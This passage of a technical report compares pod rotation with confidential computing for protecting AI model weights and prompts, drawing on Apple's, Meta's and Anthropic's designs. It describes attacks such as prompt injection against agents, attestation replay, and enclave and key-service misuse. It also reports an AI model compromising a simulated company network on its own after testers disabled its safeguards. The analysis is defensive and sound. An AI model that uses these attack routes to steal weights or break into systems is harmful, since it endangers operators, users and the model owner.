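A hostile host can sometimes break into a TEE through the programs running inside it. These programs still communicate with the outside world through the host, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that they include the software that looks up internet addresses and contacts the key service. The host might send one of them a malformed reply that exploits a bug in the code reading it, and then run commands inside the TEE. Memory encryption therefore keeps the host out only if the software inside the TEE can safely handle hostile input.

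Attestation catches an image that was poisoned after the model owner approved it, but not one in which the owner unknowingly included a malicious library. Sheriff and colleagues recommend signing and scanning images, which gives a similar check without special hardware. But on an ordinary cluster the operator's software enforces that check, so a hostile operator can skip it.

### ADA's objections to confidential computing

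Sheriff and colleagues object that confidential computing is complex and expensive, that AI agents make it harder, and that a single mistake can defeat it. They give no measurements for any of these claims.

#### Complexity

The ADA paper says that confidential computing needs special hardware and very careful design of how the hardware and firmware interact. Its introduction gives ARM's TrustZone and the TPM as examples. TrustZone divides a processor into a secure part and an ordinary part, and developers usually have to write a separate program for the secure part. A TPM stores keys and records what software has loaded, but doesn't run applications. Both are quite different from a confidential virtual machine, which can run ordinary programs.

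Confidential Containers (CoCo), an open-source project, lets Kubernetes run pods in confidential virtual machines. When Kubernetes starts a pod, a component called Kata Containers creates a small virtual machine for it inside a TEE, and Kubernetes then manages the pod as usual. NVIDIA, which publishes a reference design based on CoCo, says operators don't have to rewrite their applications or deployment files. NVIDIA sells the GPUs for such systems and doesn't report how much work a real migration took.

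CoCo makes the application easier to move, but someone still has to run the verifier and the key service, and update the reference values whenever the software changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that building a secure key service and making it check attestations correctly may be challenging. To reduce how often the reference values need updating, they suggest that the program in the TEE can be a general loader that contains no secrets and works with many models. The owner can then release a new model without changing the program or its measurement.

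Rotation is easier to install than confidential computing. A team that already uses Kubernetes adds ADA's controller and attaches a policy to each workload. But the ADA paper says operators should also sign and scan images, restrict the controller's permissions, control network traffic, keep secrets in an external manager and store logs outside the pods. A careful team would do most of this anyway, but a fair comparison has to include it because rotation protects little without it. The objection that confidential computing is complex still applies to attestation and key management, but not to the application itself.

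#### Cost

The objection that confidential computing is too expensive is weaker than it was in May 2025. Confidential computing reduces a tuned Blackwell server's output by about 3%, and rotating a very large model every hour can use more GPU time than that. The objection still holds for operators whose GPUs have no confidential mode or whose models need several servers.

#### Agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by searching files or sending messages. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Sheriff and colleagues argue that a confidential design would become even more complex if several agents exchanged data with one another and with MCP servers.

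Each agent and tool can run in its own TEE, but NVIDIA says CoCo doesn't protect the network connections between applications, so the applications have to set up secure channels themselves. Each component also has to check the others' attestation before sending them anything private. Some tools will run outside any TEE. If a doctor's AI assistant asks a public website about a patient's combination of drugs, the website receives that combination, however well the hospital's server protects its memory.

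Rotation doesn't solve that problem either, and it interrupts agents that work on a task for hours. Sheriff and colleagues propose writing an agent's memory to encrypted temporary storage with frequently changing keys, but they leave restoring long-running tasks to future work.

Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. The ADA paper proposes countering this by changing the agent's runtime environment for each session. That might break an attack that relies on a particular file or program, but it doesn't change how the model interprets the text, so the same hidden instruction can mislead the next copy of the agent. A TEE doesn't help either, because it protects the agent in the same way whether or not the agent is following malicious instructions.

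#### A single mistake

Sheriff and colleagues write that even hardware-secured systems are "always one vulnerable misconfiguration" or flawed image away from an exploit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic support confidential computing, but their list of risks bears this out:

- The key service might accept a machine in debug mode, in which an attacker can inspect the memory.
- A rule in its policy might allow decryption requests from outside the TEE.
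- The policy might still approve an old image with a known flaw, which an attacker can then run deliberately to collect the key. They call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.
- The list of outside services that the protected program may contact might be too long, which gives stolen data a way out.

A single mistake can also undermine rotation. ADA's controller might have more permissions than it needs, or a policy might leave a compromised volume attached to every new pod. So this objection isn't a reason to prefer either defence.

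A mistake can expose more when a laboratory sends its model elsewhere. If confidential computing fails in the laboratory's own data centre, the laboratory is left with roughly an ordinary server, but if it fails at the hospital, the hospital may get weights that the laboratory sent only because it trusted the hardware. The laboratory therefore has more to lose from a badly written release policy than an operator who never shared the model.

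The strongest part of the objection is that the software inside the TEE can have flaws. NVIDIA says CoCo doesn't protect against application vulnerabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing every library and open port that the protected program doesn't need, which reduces the number of flaws but can't get rid of them all. The remaining flaws are a good reason to add a defence against intruders while keeping the defence against the host.

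### What rotation can't undo

An operator can limit the damage from a stolen password by changing it, but stolen model weights keep working. Even if the laboratory closes the compromised account, fixes the flaw and replaces every server, the thief can still run the model on other hardware. The laboratory also cannot make the thief's copy refuse harmful requests or install later safety updates.

Stolen patient notes are as hard to take back as stolen model weights, because a hospital can issue a new record number but can't change the patient's medical history. Workload rotation can at least reduce how many patients' notes an intruder sees, whereas a single successful theft of the weights is a complete loss.

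Repeated attempts therefore matter a great deal. In the earlier theft model, a thief facing hourly rotation, a limit on outbound traffic and a 10% risk at each re-entry had a 19% chance of copying the whole model. If ten thieves try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.19)^10 ≈ 88%

A defence that stops four out of five attempted thefts may be good enough for something the owner can replace. For a model that many capable groups want, it only delays the loss. Delay has some value, since a model is worth less once better ones are available, but it doesn't help if the danger is that the model can assist with serious crimes.

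With confidential computing, a thief who copies the encrypted weights still needs the key to use them, but the laboratory can't get the copy back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores the encrypted weights until someone leaks the key or finds a flaw in the protection. Re-encrypting the laboratory's own file with a new key doesn't change the thief's copy, so the laboratory would have to destroy the old key or keep it secret for as long as the model matters.

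The RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite strongly recommends confidential computing, when it is available, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. To qualify, the TEE must protect against physical attacks, generate and keep the encryption key inside itself, and run only code specified in advance, audited and signed. The interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026 show that current Intel and AMD servers don't fully meet the requirement for physical protection unless someone trustworthy guards the building.

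#### The flaw that comes back

Every fresh pod has its predecessor's flaws, and a service that runs 50 copies has them in all 50 at once.

Once someone has fixed the image, rotation gets every pod running the corrected version within one rotation interval, without anyone having to find and restart forgotten copies. With confidential computing, the model owner can also refuse the key to any pod that still uses the old image. This is especially useful when another organisation runs the servers and might be slow or unwilling to update them.

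#### The orchestrator as a target

Rotation gives a lot of power to the orchestrator, the Kubernetes control plane, and Sheriff and colleagues recognise several ways an attacker could take control of it. Policy objects stored in Kubernetes configure ADA, and a malicious object, or a bug in the controller that reads it, could give an attacker wider privileges in the cluster. A poisoned component could also get into the controller's image and affect everything the controller manages.

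An attacker may be able to misuse ADA without taking it over. The paper's sample policy removes a pod's GPU after an alert for high GPU use, and a flood of long prompts could trigger that alert as easily as an intruder could. If the operator used the policy as written, an outsider with only a user account might be able to shut down the service. Limiting requests per user or requiring a second sign of intrusion before removing the GPU would reduce the risk.

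Taking over the orchestrator is less useful against a well-designed confidential service, because the attacker's own pods don't get the key.

### AI-run attacks and the rotation interval

AI models can now carry out long attacks without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that the institute, a UK government body, has built. The network has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier networks, and its designers didn't plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

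The institute gave several caveats. It switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the times don't reflect the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the model more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although the model had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute still describes the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

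Hourly rotation would restart a service's pods five times during the fastest run and 15 times during the median run. This would stop the attack if the attacker needed to stay in one pod for the whole run.

But an AI attacker doesn't have to start again after each restart. The model runs on the attacker's own computers, which also store its notes and the tools it has written. Rotation deletes the foothold in the pod but none of these. The 15.4 hours include finding a route through the network as well as using it. Repeating a known route would probably take far less time, though the figure doesn't show how much less. The attacker may also keep a foothold on a machine that nobody rotates, such as an engineer's laptop or the server that builds the images.

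The effect of rotation therefore depends on whether the operator closes the route. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the attacker can repeat a known attack in five minutes and that pods restart every hour:

| After each break-in | Time to get back in | Attacker's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fixes the flaw | 5 minutes | 92% |
| The operator fixes the flaw before the next restart | 15.4 hours to find a new one | 6% at most |

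Replacing pods more often can't make up for a missing fix. To keep out an attacker who returns in five minutes, the operator would have to replace pods more than once every five minutes. A 1 TB model that takes about 70 seconds to start would then spend at least 23% of its GPU time starting up. If the attacker needed only one minute, each pod would have to stop after running for less time than it took to start.

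The 6% in the table is optimistic in some ways, because it is based on the assumptions that the operator notices every break-in within an hour and that finding a new flaw in an AI service takes as long as crossing the whole test network did. An attacker could also collect several flaws before using any of them. Even so, the figure suggests that a team worried about AI-run attacks should work on detecting and repairing flaws faster before it works on restarting pods more often.

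Attacks outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says the attackers work faster and more persistently but exploit already known weaknesses. Restarting a pod that has a known weakness gives such an attacker another chance to exploit it.

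Safeguards on commercial models may hold back some attackers, but the agency says criminals already use cheap open models, which anyone can download and run without a company's controls. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the best open models did as well on a set of 70 hacking tasks as closed models from four to five months earlier, but were further behind in simulated networks. The AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, cautions that the results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. An operator setting a rotation interval for the next few years shouldn't assume attackers will lack a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra for that long.

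Rotation works best against an attacker who has taken over only one pod. An attacker who goes on to take over the hosts and the orchestrator can read ordinary pods directly and stop the restarts. Confidential computing still protects the weights at that point, provided the attacker hasn't also taken over the key service or found a flaw in the software inside the TEE.

### What the defender can still see

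Both defences make it harder for the operator's security team to investigate an attack. On an ordinary server, the team can examine a suspicious pod from the host, where an intruder inside the pod can't easily interfere. A TEE prevents this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that it disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters, so nobody outside can follow what the program is doing. This keeps out a hostile administrator but also hides an intruder who got in through the inference program.

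The team can run monitoring software inside the TEE instead. The intruder may then be able to switch it off, and the software adds to the code that everyone must trust. Its logs may also contain prompts, so the team has to decide what can leave the TEE. If the team turns on debug mode to see more, the key service should not release the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a machine in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE.

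Some signs of an attack remain visible from outside the machine. The host can still measure how much data leaves, even if it can't read the data, and a theft of 500 GB is hard to disguise in a service that sends short text answers. The key service can also record every request to decrypt the weights. A request at an unexpected time, or from a machine nobody meant to start, may reveal an attack that an ordinary server would not have recorded.

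With rotation, the team can inspect a running pod, but much of the evidence is lost when the pod is shut down. Logs stored outside the pod survive, but they don't contain the intruder's program if it existed only in memory.

The operator could save each pod's memory before deleting it. For the 500 GB model, saving a complete copy every hour would take up 12 TB a day for each running copy of the service. Leaving out the weights would make the files much smaller, but they would still contain users' prompts and perhaps passwords, so they would need protection too. Saving memory only after an alarm would use less storage, but it would preserve no evidence of intruders who set off no alarm, and those are the intruders against whom scheduled rotation is most valuable.

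## How deployments combine the two

Apple and Meta both run AI services on attested hardware and try to let little persist between requests or restarts. Their designs come close to the combination that Sheriff and colleagues left to future work, but are meant mainly to protect users' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design also covers the model weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. The user's device first checks which servers have valid certificates and run software listed in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

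A confidential virtual machine relies on the processor to block the host's administrators. Apple controls the whole node in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), so it removed the administrators' tools instead. A PCC node has no remote shell, debugging mode or general-purpose logging, and only metrics and log entries that Apple has specified in advance can leave it. Apple must approve every program on the node, and the node can't load or generate new code while running, so an intruder who exploits a bug has to work with the code already on the node.

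Apple also limits how long data can last. The inference program deletes a request's data after responding. The node periodically recycles the areas of memory that handled user data, in case the program missed something. At every reboot, a security processor called the Secure Enclave picks a new random encryption key for the node's data volume and doesn't save the old one, so anything written to that volume before the reboot becomes unreadable.

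This resembles rotation, but Apple's stated reason for recycling memory is to limit the harm from data left behind by mistake. Recycling memory would also disturb an intruder. Apple doesn't say how often the recycling or the reboots happen, so outsiders can't calculate how long an intruder could stay.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a server might extract data while the server is processing it. Its staff take high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch, and they check the server again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process.

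Apple also uses a measure it calls target diffusion to reduce what an attacker gains from one compromised node. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user, and the device encrypts each request for only a small group of nodes. An attacker who controls one node can read a small share of the requests but can't choose which users they come from. Target diffusion doesn't protect the model's weights, because a node has to hold them to run the model.

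### Apple's software on Google's servers

In 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, the first time it had run the service outside its own, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). The new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version of the service that combines a TEE with something very close to rotation. Apple says it recycles the shared inference software "with a short time-to-live duration". A separate process handles incoming network data first, and a dedicated confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the attested keys. An intruder who breaks into the inference program may see prompts passing through it, but won't find the keys there and loses access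 when the program is next recycled. Separating the keys matters because an attacker who stole them could keep impersonating the service after that.

Apple doesn't rely on TDX alone to keep out people with privileged access. It counts the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and promises to publish all the programs for inspection. Google Cloud says Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this purpose. Apple also keeps a public-style ledger of the hardware and can't remove entries from it undetected.

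Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A forged Intel report like those TEE.fail made possible shouldn't be enough on its own, because the attacker would also have to defeat the second vendor's check.

The announcement is good evidence that a large company considers the combination practical, but weaker evidence of how well it works. Apple doesn't give the software's lifetime or specify whether it replaces a process, a container or a whole virtual machine. It also said at launch that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period.

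AI agents make it harder to discard all data between requests. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded a new entry in the contents of Apple's PCC security guide. The entry describes an agent that holds a conversation over a lasting connection, "with bounded cross-request state". Such an agent must keep some data from one request to the next, and recycling the software partway through a task could lose that data. ADA has the same difficulty with long-running agents.

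### Meta's Private Processing and its audits

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, requires the service to be "stateless and forward secure", meaning that someone who breaks in today shouldn't be able to read yesterday's messages. The protected machine therefore manages no storage. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta also turns off the persistent attention cache, so the cache lasts only for one request. This should prevent another user from guessing prompts through a shared cache, but the model must reprocess the conversation each time.

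Meta also protects the virtual machine's clock, because a hostile host could otherwise turn it back to make expired software look current. AMD's processor provides a time counter that the hypervisor can't influence, and the virtual machine sets the counter's starting point from an authenticated time server. It can then reliably check whether software has expired or been revoked by Meta.

Two security firms have audited the service. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers an assessment that began in January 2025, and Trail of Bits carried out another before the launch. NCC Group listed 21 problems and Trail of Bits listed 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of its 28 as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational.

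One of the high-severity problems would have undermined rotation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server's attestation report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could copy its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and present the same report indefinitely. Destroying the compromised machine wouldn't have helped, because the attacker no longer needed it.

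Meta now includes a random value from the user's device in every report, so an old report fails the check. This stops replays but not relays, and Sardar and colleagues said in September that Meta's system was still open to a relay attack.

The system also loaded some configuration settings after it had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one to load a hostile library, and the attestation would still have passed. Restarts would not have fixed this, because each replacement machine that read the same settings would have loaded the library again. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and rejects dangerous ones.

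Trail of Bits also found that the user's device relied on the firmware version in the attestation report. Compromised firmware could report a false version, so the device now reads it from AMD's signed certificate. A fourth flaw, in the hardware tables that the host supplies, resembled the one in Contrast.

Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concludes that the faults lay in the implementation, not in the idea of a TEE, and expects other services to have similar faults. The firm also says that outsiders still can't fully reproduce Meta's builds.

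### Where Anthropic's design decrypts the weights

Apple and Meta run models they control, so neither design has to hide the weights from the company running the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 paper deals with the harder case, in which the model owner doesn't trust the operator.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the TEE. The operator runs an ordinary program on the host that starts the protected program and carries its messages through one fixed channel. The protected program is a general-purpose loader. It copies in the encrypted weights, obtains the key through attestation, decrypts the weights and runs the model, and it must do nothing else with the weights. The two organizations want every party to be able to inspect the loader's source code, which is possible because the loader contains no secrets.

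The design can use one key to encrypt the weights and a second key, which stays in the key service, to encrypt the first. The key service then only has to decrypt a short key and never handles the 500 GB file.

The paper compares three places for the key service:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but the company could bypass its own access rules and decrypt the weights.
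- A service on the model owner's machine avoids that risk. The owner then has to build it securely and protect its connection to the TEE.
- A service inside the TEE keeps the key in protected memory at all times. This is hard to build because some TEEs have no storage that survives a restart.

All of this is a reference design. The paper doesn't report a deployment or any tests of the complete system. Some parts are only suggestions, including training the model inside a TEE so that even its owner never has direct access to the weights.

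Another suggestion is to keep the key service offline until a machine needs to decrypt the weights, which gives a thief fewer chances to misuse it. With frequent rotation, however, the key service would have to stay online almost all the time. If an operator replaces each of 50 pods every hour, the key service receives 1,200 requests a day, or one every 72 seconds on average. A thief's request would also be harder to spot among so many routine ones. The operator could have the controller announce each planned restart, so that the key service can flag any request that doesn't match one.

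### Replacing a confidential pod, step by step

Sheriff and colleagues propose rotating pods inside TEEs, but they give the idea only one paragraph and don't describe the steps or test them. NVIDIA's description of Confidential Containers covers most of the steps. Suppose the hospital runs the laboratory's model this way and replaces the pod every hour.

In Confidential Containers, each pod has its own small virtual machine, which the server shuts down when it destroys the old pod. An intruder in the pod loses their program and their connection. If they had broken out of the container, they would normally have reached only the virtual machine's kernel, which is shut down too.

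The laboratory can't confirm that the old pod has stopped, because attestation shows only that a machine has started. If the hospital wanted the weights, it could start the new pod and secretly keep a compromised old one running. The laboratory could write its program to shut down at a set age, using a clock that the host can't alter, as Meta's system does. This would work even if the host ignored the rotation schedule, but an intruder who controlled the program could switch off the timer.

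Replacing a confidential virtual machine with a new one discards the old memory key. The processor gives each machine its own key, so nobody can use the new machine's key to decrypt what the old one left in memory. This protects the old data from someone who takes over the server the next day. It also makes an attacker's existing dictionary of ciphertexts useless, and a spying host has to find the tokeniser's table again after the restart. Rotation does not recover data that an intruder has already copied out.

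**The new pod proves what it is running.** In ordinary rotation, the hospital's cluster determines which image counts as clean, so anyone who controls the cluster can substitute another. In a combined deployment, the new virtual machine downloads and unpacks the image inside its encrypted memory. According to NVIDIA, an agent inside the machine then sends the hardware's reports to a key broker, which passes them to a separate service. That service checks them against the laboratory's current policy, so an image that the laboratory has withdrawn fails.

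The key broker releases the weights key again at each restart, so hourly restarts let the laboratory cut off a flawed version within an hour, provided that the hospital actually replaces its pods.

If the new pod starts before the old one stops, to avoid an interruption, both hold decrypted weights for a short time.

The benefit depends on how much the operator replaces. Some services run many pods inside one long-lived confidential virtual machine, and replacing a pod there renews much less than replacing the whole machine.

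| | Ordinary pod | New pod in the same confidential virtual machine | New pod with its own confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's program inside the pod | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Intruder who has broken out into the kernel | Stays in the host's kernel | Stays in the virtual machine's kernel | Removed with the virtual machine |
| Memory encryption key | None | Unchanged | New |
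| Model owner's check on the image | None | Only if each pod needs its own attestation | At every restart |
| Flaw in the approved image | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The most thorough option is also the slowest, taking roughly two to three minutes per restart for a 1 TB model. Its benefit is harder to estimate than the delay. Neither Sheriff and colleagues nor Apple reports a direct test, in which attackers would break into confidential pods rotated at different intervals and record how much data they copied each time.

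### What RAND asks for

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommends confidential computing for its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, which are meant to withstand state-sponsored groups and nation-states.

RAND requires the TEE to generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this effectively rules out the first two places for the key service, leaving only the one inside the TEE. They add that the owner of such models may also want to keep its own staff from reaching the weights directly, starting from the first stage of training.

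That requirement limits what an operator can rotate. Where a TEE has no lasting storage, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a machine that never shuts down. Restarting that machine would destroy the key, leaving no way to decrypt the stored weights. The operator could run several key machines and restart them one at a time, each getting the key from a running machine after attestation. The pods that run the model can still restart every hour because they hold only a temporary copy. Apple's design on Google's servers has a similar division, with short-lived inference software and a separate machine for the attested keys.

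Other recommendations make sense both for an ordinary commercial service and for a model that a foreign government might try to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise every operator to restrict which outside services the protected program can contact, and to avoid using one key for too many copies of a model. Sheriff and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials that renew automatically.

At SL5, RAND also recommends employing a team of experts to look for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights, including the confidential computing system. Their work would make rotation more useful too, because the next pod won't have the flaws they find and fix.
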